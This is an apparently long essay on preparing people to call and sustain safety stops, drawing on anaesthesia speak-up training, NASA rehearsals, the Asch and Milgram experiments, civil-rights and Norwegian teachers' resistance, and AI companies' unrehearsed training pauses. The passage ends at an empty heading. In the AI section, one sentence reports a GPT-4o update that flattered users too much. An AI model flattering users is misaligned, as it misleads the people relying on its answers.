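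Thiokol's engineers met similar arguments the night before the Challenger launch, and might have answered them better with practice. But Gentile starts from the assumption that the students are right, which may teach them to explain away good objections along with bad ones, and some of NASA's technical objections were reasonable. One remedy is to give the student playing the manager real evidence that the objector has not seen, as APSF did.

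### What training has changed

Researchers have measured whether trainees say they are more willing to object after this training, whether they object more often in simulations, whether they do so at work, and whether their employers then have fewer accidents. Success on one of these measures is little evidence of success on the next.

Havinga and colleagues cite work by Florian Jentsch and Kimberly Smith-Jentsch (2001) as evidence that some assertiveness programmes made people more willing to challenge superiors during training. However, the trainees knew that the instructors wanted them to speak up, and nobody's job was at stake.

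Simulation studies have had mixed results on whether training helps anaesthetists speak up. *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule* (Pian-Smith, Simon and Minehart, 2009) reported that the teaching improved how trainee anaesthetists spoke up to other doctors in simulated obstetric cases. *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) found that a workshop for fully qualified anaesthetists did not improve their speaking up.

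The later trial ran from March 2008 to February 2011 at the Center for Medical Simulation in Boston, as part of a crisis-management course that the anaesthetists had to take. Veeva's *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 71 participants. The researchers randomly chose which participants received the workshop. Raemer and colleagues describe a simulated case in which a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist caused problems, so participants had to challenge people of different standing. Afterwards the researchers asked participants what had helped them speak up or stopped them.

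The results may differ because trainees have more to learn from a formula than doctors who have spent years finding their own ways to deal with surgeons. The trial was also small. If each group had about 35 people, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is about the average effect Gollwitzer and Sheeran found for if-then plans. It could easily have missed a benefit half that size. Even so, a hospital that sends its senior staff to a single workshop has no good reason to expect them to behave differently.

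Afterwards, the anaesthetists said the main hurdles to speaking up included uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and fear of the consequences. They said that having a formula for speaking up and getting a second opinion were among the things that helped. This suggests that a script can help doctors by giving them the formula, but it cannot help them judge whether the surgeon has made a mistake.

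Nobody has shown that the training prevents accidents. In 2006 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 28 published accounts of crew resource management training in aviation and other fields. Trainees generally liked it, but the effects on learning and behaviour were mixed, and the reviewers could not tell whether it had improved safety. Havinga and colleagues take the lack of proven improvement as a sign that teaching individuals to be assertive is not enough.

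That inference may be right, but the accident record is a poor way to test it. Suppose an airline makes 300,000 flights a year and, without training, would have one serious accident per million flights, or three in ten years. If training halved the risk, it would expect one or two, and luck alone could easily produce a difference of that size. The airline would also have changed its aircraft, procedures and pilots over those ten years, which could affect the number of accidents too.

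Researchers could learn more from what people do at work. Flight data already show how often crews go around, so an airline could train a randomly chosen half of its pilots and compare the two groups a year later. Hospitals have no equivalent record, but observers could count how often juniors raise concerns and note what happens next. Such a study would also show whether colleagues become irritated by challenges that turn out to be mistaken, a side effect that simulations miss.

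Havinga and colleagues also cite research showing that speaking up depends on the listener, the atmosphere in the group and the organisation's policies. A course for juniors changes none of these. WFSA's *Patient Safety*, guidance from the world federation of anaesthetists' societies, recommends regular simulations in which different professions train together, alongside structured communication tools and anonymous reporting. In a joint simulation, the surgeon can practise stopping when a trainee says "This is a safety issue", and the trainee learns how that particular surgeon reacts, which she can't learn from an actor.

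### Rehearsing as an organisation

Some organisations build the chance to object into a routine. Before a launch or a critical stage of a flight, the person in charge of a space mission polls the team, asking the specialist at each position in turn for a "go" or "no go". Everyone has to answer, so silence can't be taken for consent, as it was on the Challenger teleconference. A compulsory cockpit call has the same advantage.

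A poll reaches only the people on the list, and Boisjoly might not have been on it. Answering "go" dozens of times can also become a reflex, and the first person to say "no go" after many "go" answers holds up everyone else. Rehearsals help if some contain a real fault, so that the team gets used to hearing "no go" and dealing with it.

Rehearsals can also teach people when not to stop. Shortly before the first Moon landing in July 1969, trainers gave NASA's flight controllers a simulated landing in which the spacecraft's computer raised an unfamiliar alarm. The controller responsible, Steve Bales, called off the landing. The trainers told him afterwards that he should have continued, because the computer was overloaded but still doing its essential work. The needless abort did no harm in a simulation, and it led his team to write down which alarms required an abort and which did not. When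 similar alarms sounded during the real descent, he and a colleague recognised them within seconds and let the landing continue.

Emergency planners distinguish exercises by how much of the response people carry out. In a tabletop exercise, managers talk through a scenario that an organiser reveals bit by bit. In a full-scale exercise, staff perform the response with real equipment, as American nuclear power plants do with local authorities every two years. A tabletop exercise costs little to run and can reveal that two managers each think the other has the authority to stop, but it cannot test whether the shutdown command works or whether the duty engineer answers the telephone at night.

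The evidence for a safety stop is usually ambiguous, and the pressure to continue comes from colleagues. A drill for one therefore has to differ from most emergency exercises, which practise responding to a disaster that everyone can see. An organiser could begin by sending a test result just over the limit to someone junior on a busy afternoon. Once that person calls the stop, other players could press for work to continue, with a customer threatening to leave, a director asking for proof of danger, and a manager suggesting that the discussion go on without the objector. The drill should include the restart decision, since many stops fail at that point, and some versions should include good evidence for resuming.

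### Whether AI companies have rehearsed a pause

In September 2023 the frontier AI company Anthropic promised to rehearse a pause in training. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks from its models, committed it to "document and test internal safety procedures", including pausing training after warning signs in a model's evaluations (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic also undertook to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. This financial commitment matters as much as the rehearsal, because a company that has promised investors a release date will be under pressure not to pause, however well its engineers know the procedure.

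By May 2025 the promise was more specific. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed incident scenarios for which the company would develop procedures, including a pause in training when a model reached one of the policy's capability thresholds, the theft of a model, and severe failures of its safeguards. "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios," the company wrote. It also promised to warn people inside the company that pauses might happen.

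Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, no longer includes the promise of exercises. None of its eight governance commitments, which range from protecting staff who report breaches to commissioning an outside review about once a year, mentions exercises or procedures for a pause. The company probably dropped the promise when it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, since its notes on later changes do not mention it. The outside reviewers check whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments, which do not include exercises.

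In the same rewrite, Anthropic narrowed the circumstances in which it commits to pausing, so it has less reason to rehearse a pause. But it still commits to delaying development in some situations and says it would strongly consider a pause in others. In either case, it would need to know who gives the order and how to carry it out.

No frontier AI company, including Anthropic, is publicly known to have rehearsed a training pause. Anthropic's public log of policy changes lists no exercise in its entries up to May 2026, though it does include small failures, such as a set of evaluations finished three days late. Anthropic may have run exercises without publicising them, particularly if they dealt with stolen models or other security matters, but outsiders cannot tell whether it kept its promise while the promise was in force.

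In a survey for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked companies whether they had held at least one full live emergency drill in the past 12 months. The drill could have been for a cyberattack or a misbehaving product rather than a training pause. Only five of the nine companies completed the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

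Z.ai, a Chinese developer, was the only company to report a drill in the Future of Life Institute's survey. It ticked every emergency measure listed but did not describe what its staff had practised. It also said it had not published a safety framework, so outsiders do not know what result would make it stop. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose "Other". OpenAI described response plans, staff on call and playbooks, while Anthropic referred the institute to its published documents. The published table shows no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta. The institute notes elsewhere that Anthropic's compliance framework provides for periodic training on incident response, which may or may not include practice.

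OpenAI told the institute that it had used its system for withdrawing a model for real in 2025, when an update to GPT-4o turned out to flatter users too much. It must have learned more about halting and restarting work from its training pauses in August and September 2026 than it could have from a tabletop exercise. But the company's leaders wanted to stop in those cases, so the events did not test what would happen if an evaluator called for a pause that the leaders opposed, or if an important customer objected.

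An AI company could test a safety stop without halting its largest training run. It could use a small run for the technical part and have the people who would make the real decision act it out while an outside evaluator watches. The exercise would still take up senior staff's time, and it might end up being done only for show. If every drill ends within an afternoon, staff may come to expect real pauses to be just as short. To avoid that, the organisers could withhold the evidence for a restart in some drills, so that participants have to leave the stop in force when the drill ends.

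## How one ally changes obedience to authority

When NASA's Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with the decision to launch Challenger, anyone who spoke up would have been the first to object. Since the 1950s psychologists have measured how much easier it is to refuse after someone else has refused. Their experiments are the main evidence for advising people to find allies before they call a stop, but they also suggest that one ally may not be enough when the pressure comes from someone in charge.

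### A partner against a unanimous majority

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, describes groups of seven to nine male students who each said aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. All but one were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student answered near the end, so he had to contradict everyone or say something he could see was false. Without this pressure, people get fewer than 1% of the answers wrong. Against a unanimous majority, 123 students went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter of them never did.

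A single opponent hardly swayed anyone. Two opponents raised the error rate to 13.6% and three to 31.8%, but larger majorities added little. Breaking the majority's unanimity made far more difference, and students made only a quarter as many errors when one other person gave the right answers. The error rate still fell to 9% when the dissenter chose a line further from the correct length than the majority's choice. An engineer who objects to a launch for a poor reason may therefore make it easier for a colleague to object for a better reason.

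Asch also tested what happens when the support ends. A partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. During those six rounds, 18 of 27 students stayed completely independent. Once the partner switched, the students' errors rose at once to about the level of those who had never had a partner. Errors rose less if the partner instead left the room for an appointment with the dean. When Robert Lund voted to launch, Thiokol's engineers lost an ally to the other side, the kind of loss that raised errors more in Asch's experiment.

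The basic result has held up. FORRT's *Conformity*, a chapter in an open textbook, gives error rates of 32% without a partner and 5% with one, which differ slightly from the figures in Asch's article but show the same effect. In 2023 Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the unanimous-majority experiment with 210 participants and found an error rate of 33%. Paying people for correct answers lowered it to 25%, so the incentive reduced conformity but did not eliminate it.

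### Two colleagues who walk away

Asch's students faced pressure only from their equals. Milgram (1965), in *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, tested whether allies also help against someone giving orders. In his basic procedure, an experimenter at Yale told a volunteer to teach word pairs to a man strapped into a chair in the next room. After each mistake, the volunteer had to give the man a shock one step stronger than the last, on a machine with 30 switches from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor. He first protested vehemently at 150 volts, and whenever the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. Of 40 men who did this alone, 26 continued to 450 volts.

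Another 40 men each worked with two fellow "teachers", who were also actors. One read out the words, the other said whether the answers were right, and the real participant gave the shocks. After the 150-volt shock, the first actor said he would not continue, because of the learner's complaints, and sat down elsewhere in the room. The second did the same after 210 volts. The experimenter then ordered the participant to carry on by himself. Of the 40 participants, 36 refused at some point, compared with 14 of those who had worked alone.

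In a third version, with 40 more men, both actors obeyed throughout and told anyone who wavered that he couldn't quit. This made little difference, and 29 of the 40 went to the end. Milgram suggested that anyone whom obedient colleagues might have persuaded was already obeying the experimenter. The table shows the last shock that participants gave before refusing.

| Last shock given | Alone | Two peers refuse | Two peers obey |
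|---|---|---|---|
| Below 150 volts | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 150 volts (first peer quits) | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 165–195 volts | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 210 volts (second peer quits) | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 225–435 volts | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| 450 volts (never refused) | 26 | 4 | 29 |

The first actor's refusal had a modest effect. After he left and before the second actor did, 12 participants stopped, compared with seven at the same stage among those working alone. With groups this small, that difference could be due to chance. When the second actor left, 12 of the remaining 27 participants stopped immediately, while nobody working alone stopped at that point. Some of the 12 may have been responding late to the first refusal, but one ally alone clearly did not produce the famous result.

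Of the 36 participants who refused, 27 said they would have stopped without the actors' example, and only four said it had been decisive. Since just 14 of 40 men stopped when alone, many of the 27 must have been mistaken. Asch's students likewise denied that their partner had made them independent. People's own accounts are therefore a poor guide to how much they depend on colleagues, which is a reason to be wary of the survey in which airline pilots said their peers had little influence on their decision to land.

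### The point at which people refuse

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 in which obeying meant going to the maximum voltage. Most of the 740 participants refused, and 43.6% obeyed. Of the 14 features coded for each version, eight independently affected obedience. Explicit orders to raise the voltage mattered most, followed by peers who refused. People also obeyed less when the experimenter left the room, when two experimenters disagreed, and when the learner was nearby or was a friend or relative.

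Only one of the 21 versions in the pooled analysis had peers who refused, the one with 40 men described above, so the analysis adds no new evidence about allies, but it does allow comparison with other versions. Only 4 of 20 people went to the end when one experimenter told them to stop and another told them to continue, so a dissenting superior may help as much as dissenting colleagues. By contrast, 37 of 40 stayed to the end when they only read out the words and somebody else pressed the switches. Many people in a large organisation are in that position. They write the schedule or book the equipment, and may never see their part as something they could refuse.

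Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, found that in all eight experiments he analysed, people were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be let out. Of those who refused, 37% did so at that point and 11% at 315 volts, the next most common point, according to Miller's *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*. Refusals did not rise with the learner's growing expressions of pain. Packer's explanation is that those who refused thought the learner's right to end the experiment overrode the experimenter's orders.

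A steady increase gives people no obvious place to stop, since anyone who has just given 135 volts can hardly call 150 outrageous. NASA's engineers had a similar difficulty with the O-ring damage. A request to be released is different because it raises the question of whether the experimenter may continue at all. Someone who expects pressure could base an if-then plan on an event like this, for example a failed test or a crew member asking to stop. Packer's analysis cannot prove that this would work, because the request always came at the same voltage and nobody compared the results with an experiment that had no such request.

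Refusing early seems to matter, because only seven of the 33 people who went past 150 volts alone stopped later. But among those whose peers refused, 32 of the 36 who went past 150 volts eventually stopped. A colleague who has already agreed to too much may still change his mind when others refuse, so it is worth asking him to join them.

### When one refusal made little difference

In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's experiment. To spare participants the distress Milgram's had suffered, he ended each session once they had decided whether to go beyond 150 volts. In the basic version, 70% were willing to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's. In another version, participants first watched someone else refuse and then had to take over. Burger had expected this to reduce obedience substantially, but 63% were still willing to continue.

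There were 40 participants in the first group and 30 in the second, too few to rule out a fall in obedience of nearly 30 percentage points or a slight rise. Miller notes that Burger used one refuser where Milgram used two, and that Burger's refuser acted less dramatically and before the participant had done anything. Miller also suspects that Burger's participants felt less torn about continuing. People who feel little conflict have less use for someone else's example. Burger had screened out more than half of the volunteers, partly to exclude anyone who might find the experiment too stressful, and had told participants repeatedly that they could leave and keep their $50.

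Burger's result also fits Milgram's figures better than the headline comparison suggests. Only three of Milgram's participants stopped immediately after the first actor refused at 150 volts, whereas six of those working alone stopped at that voltage. If Milgram had ended his sessions there, as Burger did, he too would have found no benefit from seeing one person refuse.

### Why a second refuser might matter

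Someone who sees one person refuse cannot tell whether that person is unusually squeamish or reacting as most people would. A second refusal makes refusing look more normal. It also damages the experimenter's authority, since he has now failed twice to make someone obey. Once both colleagues have left, the participant can no longer share responsibility for the shocks with them. Milgram offered all three explanations, among several others, but his experiment could not separate them.

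Yet in Asch's experiment one partner was enough, perhaps because the student only had to report what he saw, as the experimenter had asked, whereas Milgram's participants had to stop the experiment itself. Similarly, an engineer who has to tell a customer that there will be no launch probably needs more support than one who is only asked for a reading.

It may also matter that Milgram's refusers were colleagues. They had worked beside the participant for at least ten shocks, and after refusing they stayed in the room, where they could see whether he carried on. One man who stopped at 210 volts said he had not wanted to seem "callous and cruel" to the other two. Burger's participants saw someone refuse before they had started themselves. Burger changed the number of refusers, the timing and the manner of refusal all at once, so his study cannot show which change mattered.

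People planning to object could guard against all of these possibilities by recruiting at least two colleagues who do the same work, agreeing on when to speak, and making sure that everyone stays in the meeting after refusing. On the night before the Challenger launch, Allan McDonald was arguing in Florida while the engineers who agreed with him were in Utah on a muted line.

### What the participants believed

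Gina Perry, one of the researchers behind *Meta-Milgram*, has also examined Milgram's archive at Yale. Haslam and colleagues summarise two of the problems such work has exposed. Recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his script to press people to continue, and many participants seem to have doubted the shocks were real. In 2020 Perry and three colleagues published an analysis of an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of the 23 versions of Milgram's experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts.

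This casts doubt on the headline obedience rate, since some of the people who "obeyed" may have thought that nobody was being hurt. It also makes the finding about peers harder to interpret, because the actors who walked out may have emboldened the participants or may have convinced them that the learner was suffering. Either effect would be useful in a workplace, but a colleague could produce the second by explaining the danger, without refusing anything.

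Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) argue that people follow an authority when they identify with it and believe in its goals. They dispute that Milgram's participants were submitting to orders. With Joanne Smith, they asked social psychologists and students to read descriptions of 15 versions of Milgram's experiment and judge how far participants would have identified with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in versions where the raters expected participants to identify with the experimenter. However, the raters were outsiders making guesses, and the psychologists among them probably knew Milgram's results.

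Some of Milgram's participants sounded like willing helpers. One who obeyed to the end said he had felt like stopping when the others did, but worried about how many months the researchers would need to finish if everyone quit. The experimenter's bluntest command, "You have no other choice, you must go on", also failed with everyone who heard it in Burger's study. That evidence is limited, because the experimenter gave the command only to people who had already resisted three milder prompts.

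If Reicher and Haslam are right, allies will persuade more people by refusing for the sake of the shared goal than by attacking the person in charge. For example, an engineer could say that a launch in the cold puts the whole shuttle programme at risk. Colleagues who believe in the programme could then support the stop without feeling disloyal.

### From the laboratory to a job

The participants in these experiments were strangers who met for about an hour, with no careers or friendships at stake, and Milgram's volunteers received their $4.50 whatever they did. At work, a manager can keep up the pressure for months and reward those who carry on, but employees also have time to find out who agrees with them. The Conversation's *Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments*, written by the *Meta-Milgram* researchers, points out that the laboratory isolated people who might elsewhere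 have looked for allies.

The allies were actors told to refuse, so the experiments cannot show how often a real colleague would refuse or how refusals spread through a large workforce. The right choice was also unusually clear, since Asch's students could see the correct line and Milgram's participants could hear a man demanding to be let out. People deciding on a safety stop often disagree in good faith about the danger, and an ally can strengthen a mistaken objection as easily as a sound one.

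Milgram's participants had also seen two people defy the experimenter and face only some argument, which he thought might be one reason they did the same. Employees, by contrast, may see the first person to refuse lose a promotion or a job. No experiment described here tested whether people still join a refusal after seeing that.

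## How protest movements prepare people to hold out

Protest organisers often have to recruit people who have seen others beaten, jailed or fired for refusing. They prepare recruits for this in ways that are often mundane, such as deciding who will collect the children from school. However, most of the evidence that these preparations work comes from campaigns that won, and one of the most famous groups to hold out, the Norwegian teachers of 1942, had no training.

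### What people arrange in advance

Nonviolent-action training usually includes role-play. Some trainees play demonstrators while others play hecklers or police officers, who shout at them, shove them and drag them away. Then everyone discusses the scene and swaps parts. Workplace simulations of speaking up mostly end soon after the trainee objects, but protest trainers also rehearse the punishment that follows. Rehearsal makes real abuse less of a shock, and trainees who discover that they would hit back can take a job away from the front line.

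Many campaigns also divide people into affinity groups, small teams of typically five to 20 people who know one another. The members train together, decide together how much risk to take, and try to stay together if the police arrest them. A frightened member has friends to talk to, and the group will notice if someone is missing. The Clamshell Alliance, which opposed a nuclear power station at Seabrook, New Hampshire, organised its 1977 occupation of the site this way and expected everyone who took part to train first.

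Protest groups agree beforehand on what they will refuse and how they will word the refusal. Members then know which request to turn down if an opponent asks for a little more each time, as Milgram's experimenter did, and they don't have to compose an answer during an interrogation.

Some members take support roles in which they do not risk arrest. They keep a list of who has gone in, look after keys and medicines, telephone relatives and find out where the police have taken people. Legal and hardship funds pay for bail, lawyers and lost wages. This help lets people with families hold out for longer, at least until the money runs out.

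Jail solidarity means prisoners refuse separate deals. They may decline to pay bail, give their names or plead guilty until the authorities offer everyone the same terms. If prisoners accept separate deals, officials can release the most hesitant people early and bring heavier charges against the leaders. At Seabrook, police arrested 1,414 people, and hundreds refused bail. New Hampshire had to hold them in National Guard armouries, and after almost two weeks it released the last of them without bail.

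Finally, campaigns arrange replacements for people who may be arrested. If a second group is ready to sit down when the police remove the first, the arrests do not end the protest. Deputies can also take over from arrested leaders if they know the plans and others already accept their authority.

### The Nashville workshops

James Lawson, a Methodist minister, had gone to prison for refusing to serve in the Korean War and had studied Gandhi's methods in India. From 1958 he ran workshops on nonviolence in Nashville, Tennessee, where department stores sold goods to black customers but would not serve them at their lunch counters. By the autumn of 1959 he was holding the workshops every week in a church basement. Most participants were students from the city's black colleges, including Diane Nash and John Lewis, later a congressman.

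*“Movement Schools” and Dialogical Diffusion of Nonviolent Praxis* (Isaac, Cornfield and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with people from the movement and describes the workshops as schools where participants analysed, debated and adapted Gandhi's methods before trying them in dangerous places. The participants also helped to choose the target. Clark and Coy (2015) quote Lawson recalling how people described shopping downtown, where a mother might have to tell her child not to play on a store's carousel while other children rode it. Lawson said that by the end of those sessions he knew they had to begin with the signs, restaurants and lunch counters downtown.

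For the role-play, students sat in a row of chairs as if at a counter. Others called them names, blew smoke in their faces and pushed them to the floor, while the students practised protecting their heads without hitting back. Late in 1959, small groups tried out the plan at two department stores. They asked for service, talked to the manager when the staff refused, and left.

The Nashville sit-ins began on 13 February 1960, after students in Greensboro, North Carolina, had started their own. Many of the new volunteers had never attended a workshop, so Lewis and another student wrote out rules for them. SNCC Digital Gateway, a history site about the student movement, quotes some of these, including "Don't strike back or curse if abused" and an instruction to report serious incidents to the leader. Most participants therefore had little more to guide them than the written rules and the example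 of a smaller, trained group.

On 27 February white youths attacked the students at the counters, and police arrested about 80 demonstrators. As officers led one group away, another took its seats. A judge fined the students $50 each, but Nash and others chose jail over paying. Within days, Vanderbilt University expelled Lawson. The sit-ins continued without a break in leadership because the students he taught had already been running them.

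Six downtown stores opened their lunch counters to black customers on 10 May. *Making of a Movement* (Cornfield et al., 2021) reports that the campaign ended segregation in downtown public accommodations by 1962, two years before the Civil Rights Act. Training was only part of the reason. Black residents had boycotted the stores that spring, and in April somebody bombed the house of the students' lawyer, prompting thousands to march on city hall.

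The clearest sign that the Nashville students were unusually well prepared came in May 1961, after mobs in Alabama burned a bus and beat the first Freedom Riders, who were testing whether southern bus stations obeyed court rulings against segregation. The original riders gave up and flew out, but Nashville students who knew what had happened travelled to Alabama to take their places. Isaac, Cornfield and Dickerson (2024), in *How Movements (Sometimes) Move*, credit people trained in Nashville with saving the rides. They compare the city to a military base from which trained people went out to help campaigns elsewhere, and they list trust and strong personal bonds among the things the students took with them. Their account relies on histories and interviews with participants, though, and they chose Nashville because it was exemplary.

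### Why some volunteers never reached Mississippi

In 1964 civil rights groups recruited northern students, most of them white, to register black voters and teach in Mississippi that summer. Early in the project, called Freedom Summer, local Ku Klux Klan members murdered three of its workers. The organisers kept the application forms, so the sociologist Doug McAdam could later compare 720 people who went with 241 who had applied but withdrew. (A review of his book on the project in the French journal Contretemps gives the second figure as 239.) The comparison is unusually useful because histories of a protest normally leave out the people who stayed at home.

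In 1986 McAdam reported that the applicants who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and stronger ties to other participants than those who withdrew. He could measure these ties because applicants had listed people they wanted the organisers to keep informed about their summer, and some had named other applicants. The two groups did not differ much in conviction. The blog post *Activism and social linkages* (2017) quotes a passage, apparently from McAdam's book, that describes the volunteers as not "appreciably more committed" than those who withdrew.

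A student whose friend is also going has company and would have to explain withdrawing to someone whose opinion matters. But McAdam could not assign friends at random. People who had already done civil rights work would have met other activists through it, and whatever drew them to the cause might also have kept them from dropping out. McAdam included earlier activism among the factors he compared, but he could learn little from application forms about students' temperament or how strongly their parents objected. A close friend's withdrawal might also make a student more likely to withdraw.

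The study measured who turned up rather than who held out, and it provides little evidence about training. Volunteers trained in Ohio just before they left for Mississippi, when most had already decided to go. The organisers asked them to bring $500 for bail and pay their own living costs, which must have put off applicants without savings. A hardship fund would have let more of them take part.

### The Norwegian teachers

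In February 1942 Vidkun Quisling, the fascist leader who headed Norway's government under the German occupation, created a compulsory league for teachers and a compulsory youth organisation modelled on the Hitler Youth. Sharp's 1958 pamphlet *Tyranny Could Not Quell Them* is one of the fullest accounts in English of what followed. It is based largely on the memories of Haakon Holmboe, a teacher in the small town of Hamar.

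By then the teachers had agreed on their limits. After the regime took over their unions in 1941, an underground leadership had passed round a list of four things to refuse: joining Quisling's party, teaching its propaganda, taking orders from outside the school authorities, and working with its youth movement. Resistance leaders met secretly in Oslo that February and decided that teachers should refuse the league, because if they accepted it they would have no obvious later point at which to resist.

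A friend met Holmboe at the railway station and gave him a matchbox containing a short statement. It said that the writer could not take part in the party's education of the young, and ended, "I cannot regard myself as a member of the new teachers' organisation." Each teacher was to copy it out, sign it and post it personally on 20 February. The organisers considered having each district post its letters in a bundle, so that everyone could see who else had written, but decided against it. One nervous teacher in the mountains rang Holmboe before posting his letter to check that the others were going ahead.

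According to Sharp, between 8,000 and 10,000 of the country's 12,000 teachers wrote, or at least two-thirds of the profession. Other counts are higher. The Barents Observer's *70 years anniversary for teachers’ resistance* gives 12,000 of 14,000, and a wartime report in TIME put the share who refused to join at about 98%.

The government threatened to treat the letters as resignations and closed the schools for a month, blaming a fuel shortage even though firewood was plentiful. It then gave objectors until 15 March to comply or lose their jobs, pay and pensions. Most teachers in Holmboe's district were already giving 2% of their income to the resistance, and other people now contributed too. Holmboe received 20,000 kroner (about £1,000 at the time) to distribute and never learned for certain where it came from. Parents sent tens of thousands of protest letters, according to Sharp, or 200,000,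 according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database.

On 20 March police began arresting about 1,100 male teachers, between 11 and 14% of those who had signed. If only a few hundred had signed, the regime could have arrested them all, but it could not lock up the two-thirds of the profession who had signed and still run the schools. At one school where the police wanted eight teachers, the staff met and chose the eight themselves, taking age, health and dependants into account. While the men were imprisoned, their families received roughly what the men had earned.

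The Germans took 687 of the prisoners to a camp at Jørstadmoen. For about a week guards starved them and made them crawl through deep snow, promising to stop if they withdrew their protests. Before the Germans questioned the oldest men, aged 55 to 59, the younger ones told them that nobody would blame them for giving in, but none of the older men did. Only 32 of the 687 gave way. Holmboe admitted that he did not know what would have happened after two or three more days, or if the Germans had begun shooting people.

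Teachers who were still free heard rumours that the Gestapo would shoot ten of the prisoners unless the protests stopped, and some wanted to give in to save them. Holmboe's wife, Lotte, went to one of these teachers and told him, "The wives don't want you to give in." When the schools reopened in April, the teachers went back to work but told their classes that they did not belong to the league.

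Two ships took 646 of the prisoners to Kirkenes, in the Arctic near the Soviet front, where they unloaded cargo and built a road. One died in a work accident. Local people risked prison to help them. Langseth (2020), in *Lærerfanger blant vegfolk og «todter»*, describes bakers diverting bread meant for German troops, and an anonymous gift of 2,000 kroner that the road engineer collected at the post office. Meanwhile, the regime had backed down. On 25 April it issued a circular that in effect suspended the league's activities, and in May Quisling shouted at the staff of one school that they had destroyed everything for him. The last prisoners came home in November.

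### How far the teachers really held out

Later accounts often tell this as a simple victory, as in Norwegian SciTech News' *When 1100 teachers defied Hitler — and won!* (2023). But Hetland, Karcher and Simonsen (2020) write in *Navigating troubled waters* that most of the deported teachers eventually signed a declaration that they had formally joined the league. Sharp mentions a statement of this kind only for about 150 sick men, and says that the rest went home without signing anything. The two versions are hard to reconcile, and Sharp's depends heavily on one participant's memory 16 years later. Hetland and colleagues still agree with him about the result. They call the signatures an empty gesture because the party had more or less stopped trying to make teachers spread its ideology.

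In Sharp's account, the sick teachers could go home before the winter if they signed, so the whole group met to discuss it. Some thought each man should decide for himself, but the majority recommended that the sick should sign, as wounded soldiers leave the front. By deciding together, the teachers made an exception for the sick men without turning them into deserters, and about 500 others stayed on.

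Hetland and colleagues also point out that the teachers were lucky in their opponent. The German commissioner, Josef Terboven, took little interest in schools and left them to Quisling's party, which was incompetent. By the time he and Quisling ordered the arrests, the teachers had achieved much of what they wanted. The Germans cared far more about the police and treated them more harshly. In August 1943 they arrested nearly 500 police officers, more than a tenth of the force, and later sent 271 of them to a concentration camp.

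The police had shown some willingness to resist. In December 1940 the police chief in Kristiansand resigned rather than cooperate closely with the party's paramilitaries, and 61 of his 64 men resigned with him. The authorities quickly removed him, and his men went back to work almost at once. They had followed one admired leader and had nobody to take over, whereas the teachers' unions had continued underground after the regime took them over. Even a deputy might not have been enough to keep the refusal going, because the police were used to obeying orders and had many party members in their ranks.

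### Whether the preparation made the difference

The Norwegian case suggests that people can hold out without formal training if they have agreed limits, money for their families and a way to pass messages. We can't be sure that these arrangements caused the success, because the teachers also shared strong democratic convictions and had the support of the church and parents. Holmboe doubted that they could have won without knowing that the Allies were fighting the same enemy. He also thought that some of the men in Kirkenes would have withdrawn their protests after a month or two if anyone had given them the chance.

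A fair test of training would compare people who had it with similar people who did not. *Preparation Pathways and Movement Participation* partly does this. It distinguishes members of the Nashville movement who prepared in the workshops from those who had learned through earlier nonviolent protests, and finds that both routes worked well. But everyone in the sample had joined the movement. Someone willing to spend evenings in a church basement being pushed off a chair by other students was probably determined already, and the study cannot show how he would have behaved without the workshops. An organiser with more applicants than places could assign the places by lot, then compare how many people in each group were still taking part a few months later.

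Some campaigns failed despite training. Cordell Reagon, a veteran of the Nashville movement, helped to run nonviolence workshops in Albany, Georgia, where hundreds of people went to jail in late 1961 and 1962. The police chief, Laurie Pritchett, had arranged to use jails in the surrounding counties, and he still had cells available when the campaign ran out of volunteers. When Martin Luther King chose jail over a fine in July 1962, somebody paid the fine and the police made him leave. The campaign ended that summer without desegregating the city. Jail solidarity works only if keeping the prisoners causes the authorities more trouble than they are willing to accept.

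A year after the Clamshell Alliance's success at Seabrook, state officials offered it a legal site for a rally in June 1978 if it gave up its plan for another occupation. The coordinating committee accepted without first getting agreement from the affinity groups, which were supposed to make such decisions. Thousands came to the rally, but the Alliance split over the deal and over whether protesters should cut through fences. Members had prepared to refuse separate deals in jail, but the Alliance had not settled who could accept a deal on behalf of everyone.

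Protesters also usually agree about what is wrong, as the students at Nashville's lunch counters did about segregation, whereas colleagues considering a safety stop often do not. A manager who asks for one more test is also harder to unite against than Quisling was. Even within politics, a clear opponent seems to help. openDemocracy's *Civil resistance in North America* suggests that struggles inside democracies may be harder to organise than those against very unpopular regimes.

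Solidarity can also make a stop harder to lift. Someone who has promised friends not to give in may find it hard to tell them that the new test results look good. A group planning to hold a stop could therefore agree beforehand on both what it will refuse and what evidence would change its mind. It could also meet to consider any exception, as the prisoners at Kirkenes did.

### What an employer can adopt

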